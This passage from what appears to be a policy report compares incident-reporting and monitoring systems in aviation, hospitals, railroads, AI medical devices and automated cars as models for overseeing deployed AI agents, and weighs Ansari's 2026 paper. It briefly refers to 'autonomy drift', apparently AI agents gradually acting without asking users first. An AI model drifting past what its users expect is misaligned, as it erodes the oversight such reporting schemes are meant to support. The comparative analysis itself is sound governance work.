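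NHTSA can also penalize a company that leaves something out of a report, while NASA has no comparable power over pilots. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her along the road. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, omitted the dragging from its first reports to NHTSA, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

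A crash is unusually easy to define in a reporting rule, because the cars are damaged and somebody may call the police. If drivers began watching the road less as they grew used to the software, reports filed under the order wouldn't show it, at least until some drivers crashed. That gradual loss of attention is the closest parallel in this case to autonomy drift.

### What the better copies had in common

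Aviation largely meets four conditions that the other fields meet to varying degrees: reporters share a professional culture, reporters trust whoever holds the reports, similar events happen often enough to compare, and somebody can act on the findings.

| Case | Shared professional culture | Frequent, comparable events | Trusted holder | Someone able to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Strong | Yes | Yes, NASA | Yes, though the FAA may be slow |
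| Hospitals | Divided among professions | Frequent, but hard to compare | Varies | Usually only within one hospital |
| Railroads | Strong among crews, with distrust of managers | Yes | Often, but one freight railroad objected to NASA | Yes at Sites 1 to 3, much less at Site 4 |
| AI medical devices | Weak | Too few reports, and uneven ones | Little evidence either way | Yes, manufacturers and the FDA |
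| Automated cars | Weak among drivers | Yes for crashes, but mileage is often missing | Less necessary, since reporting is compulsory | Yes, manufacturers and NHTSA |

Whether reports improve safety seems to depend most on having somebody able and willing to act on them. Site 4 had the same kind of workforce and the same reporting process as the other railroad sites, and more reports, but it made few corrections. The disputes over discipline also damaged trust, so the comparison isn't clean. Aviation alerts don't always lead to action either. AHRQ's *How Safe Is Our Health Care System?*, a US health agency's summary of a presentation by aviation officials, cites studies in which 40% of users took action in response to an ASRS alert.

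A shared culture matters much more for problems that are easy to overlook than for events that are hard to hide and that companies must report by law. Pilots learn the same procedures and can recognize when someone departs from them, while a nurse, a surgeon and a pharmacist may each interpret the same event differently. People who use AI agents are even more varied than hospital staff. A professional programmer and someone planning a holiday have no common idea of which actions an agent should ask about first.

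AI developers can supply comparable events much more easily than hospitals can, because they have traces. But Site 1's departure shows that a custodian needs the trust of both companies and individual reporters, at least while companies are free to leave.

### Drug safety for monitoring, aviation for incidents

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) considers anti-money-laundering checks, drug safety and aviation as guides for governing AI in use. Ansari regards the financial checks as the closest in structure, since banks already examine huge numbers of transactions, but finds drug safety the better guide for monitoring what deployed AI can do, because drug regulators study a product as people actually use it. For incident reporting, Ansari prefers aviation, which separates reporting from liability and keeps operators, regulators and investigators apart. These are reasoned judgments, and although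 the paper rates the readiness of twenty ways to govern AI, it doesn't score the three precedents.

On drug safety, Ansari is right about what to study but points to the wrong tool. Ansari's examples are the American and European databases of adverse-event reports, and the FDA's experience with AI devices shows how little such reports reveal about changes in performance. Sentinel, which counts events in insurers' records, would be a better model. Ansari also argues that a regulator-run system helps when the company deploying a product can't be trusted. That is only partly true of drugs, because most reports reach the FDA through manufacturers.

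Aviation also has useful monitoring methods. Flight recordings showed that business-jet crews were skipping a safety check, which is closer to autonomy drift than anything in a drug database. Measuring capability is also the wrong way to detect drift.

The aviation model has stronger support, since the railroads' results suggest that confidential incident reporting can work outside aviation. The railroads had managers, union representatives and federal inspectors work out together what had gone wrong, rather than keeping operators, regulators and investigators apart. The evaluators still credited the program with fewer derailments at three of the four sites. The important separation was between these reviewers and the workers' names, which an outside body had already removed.
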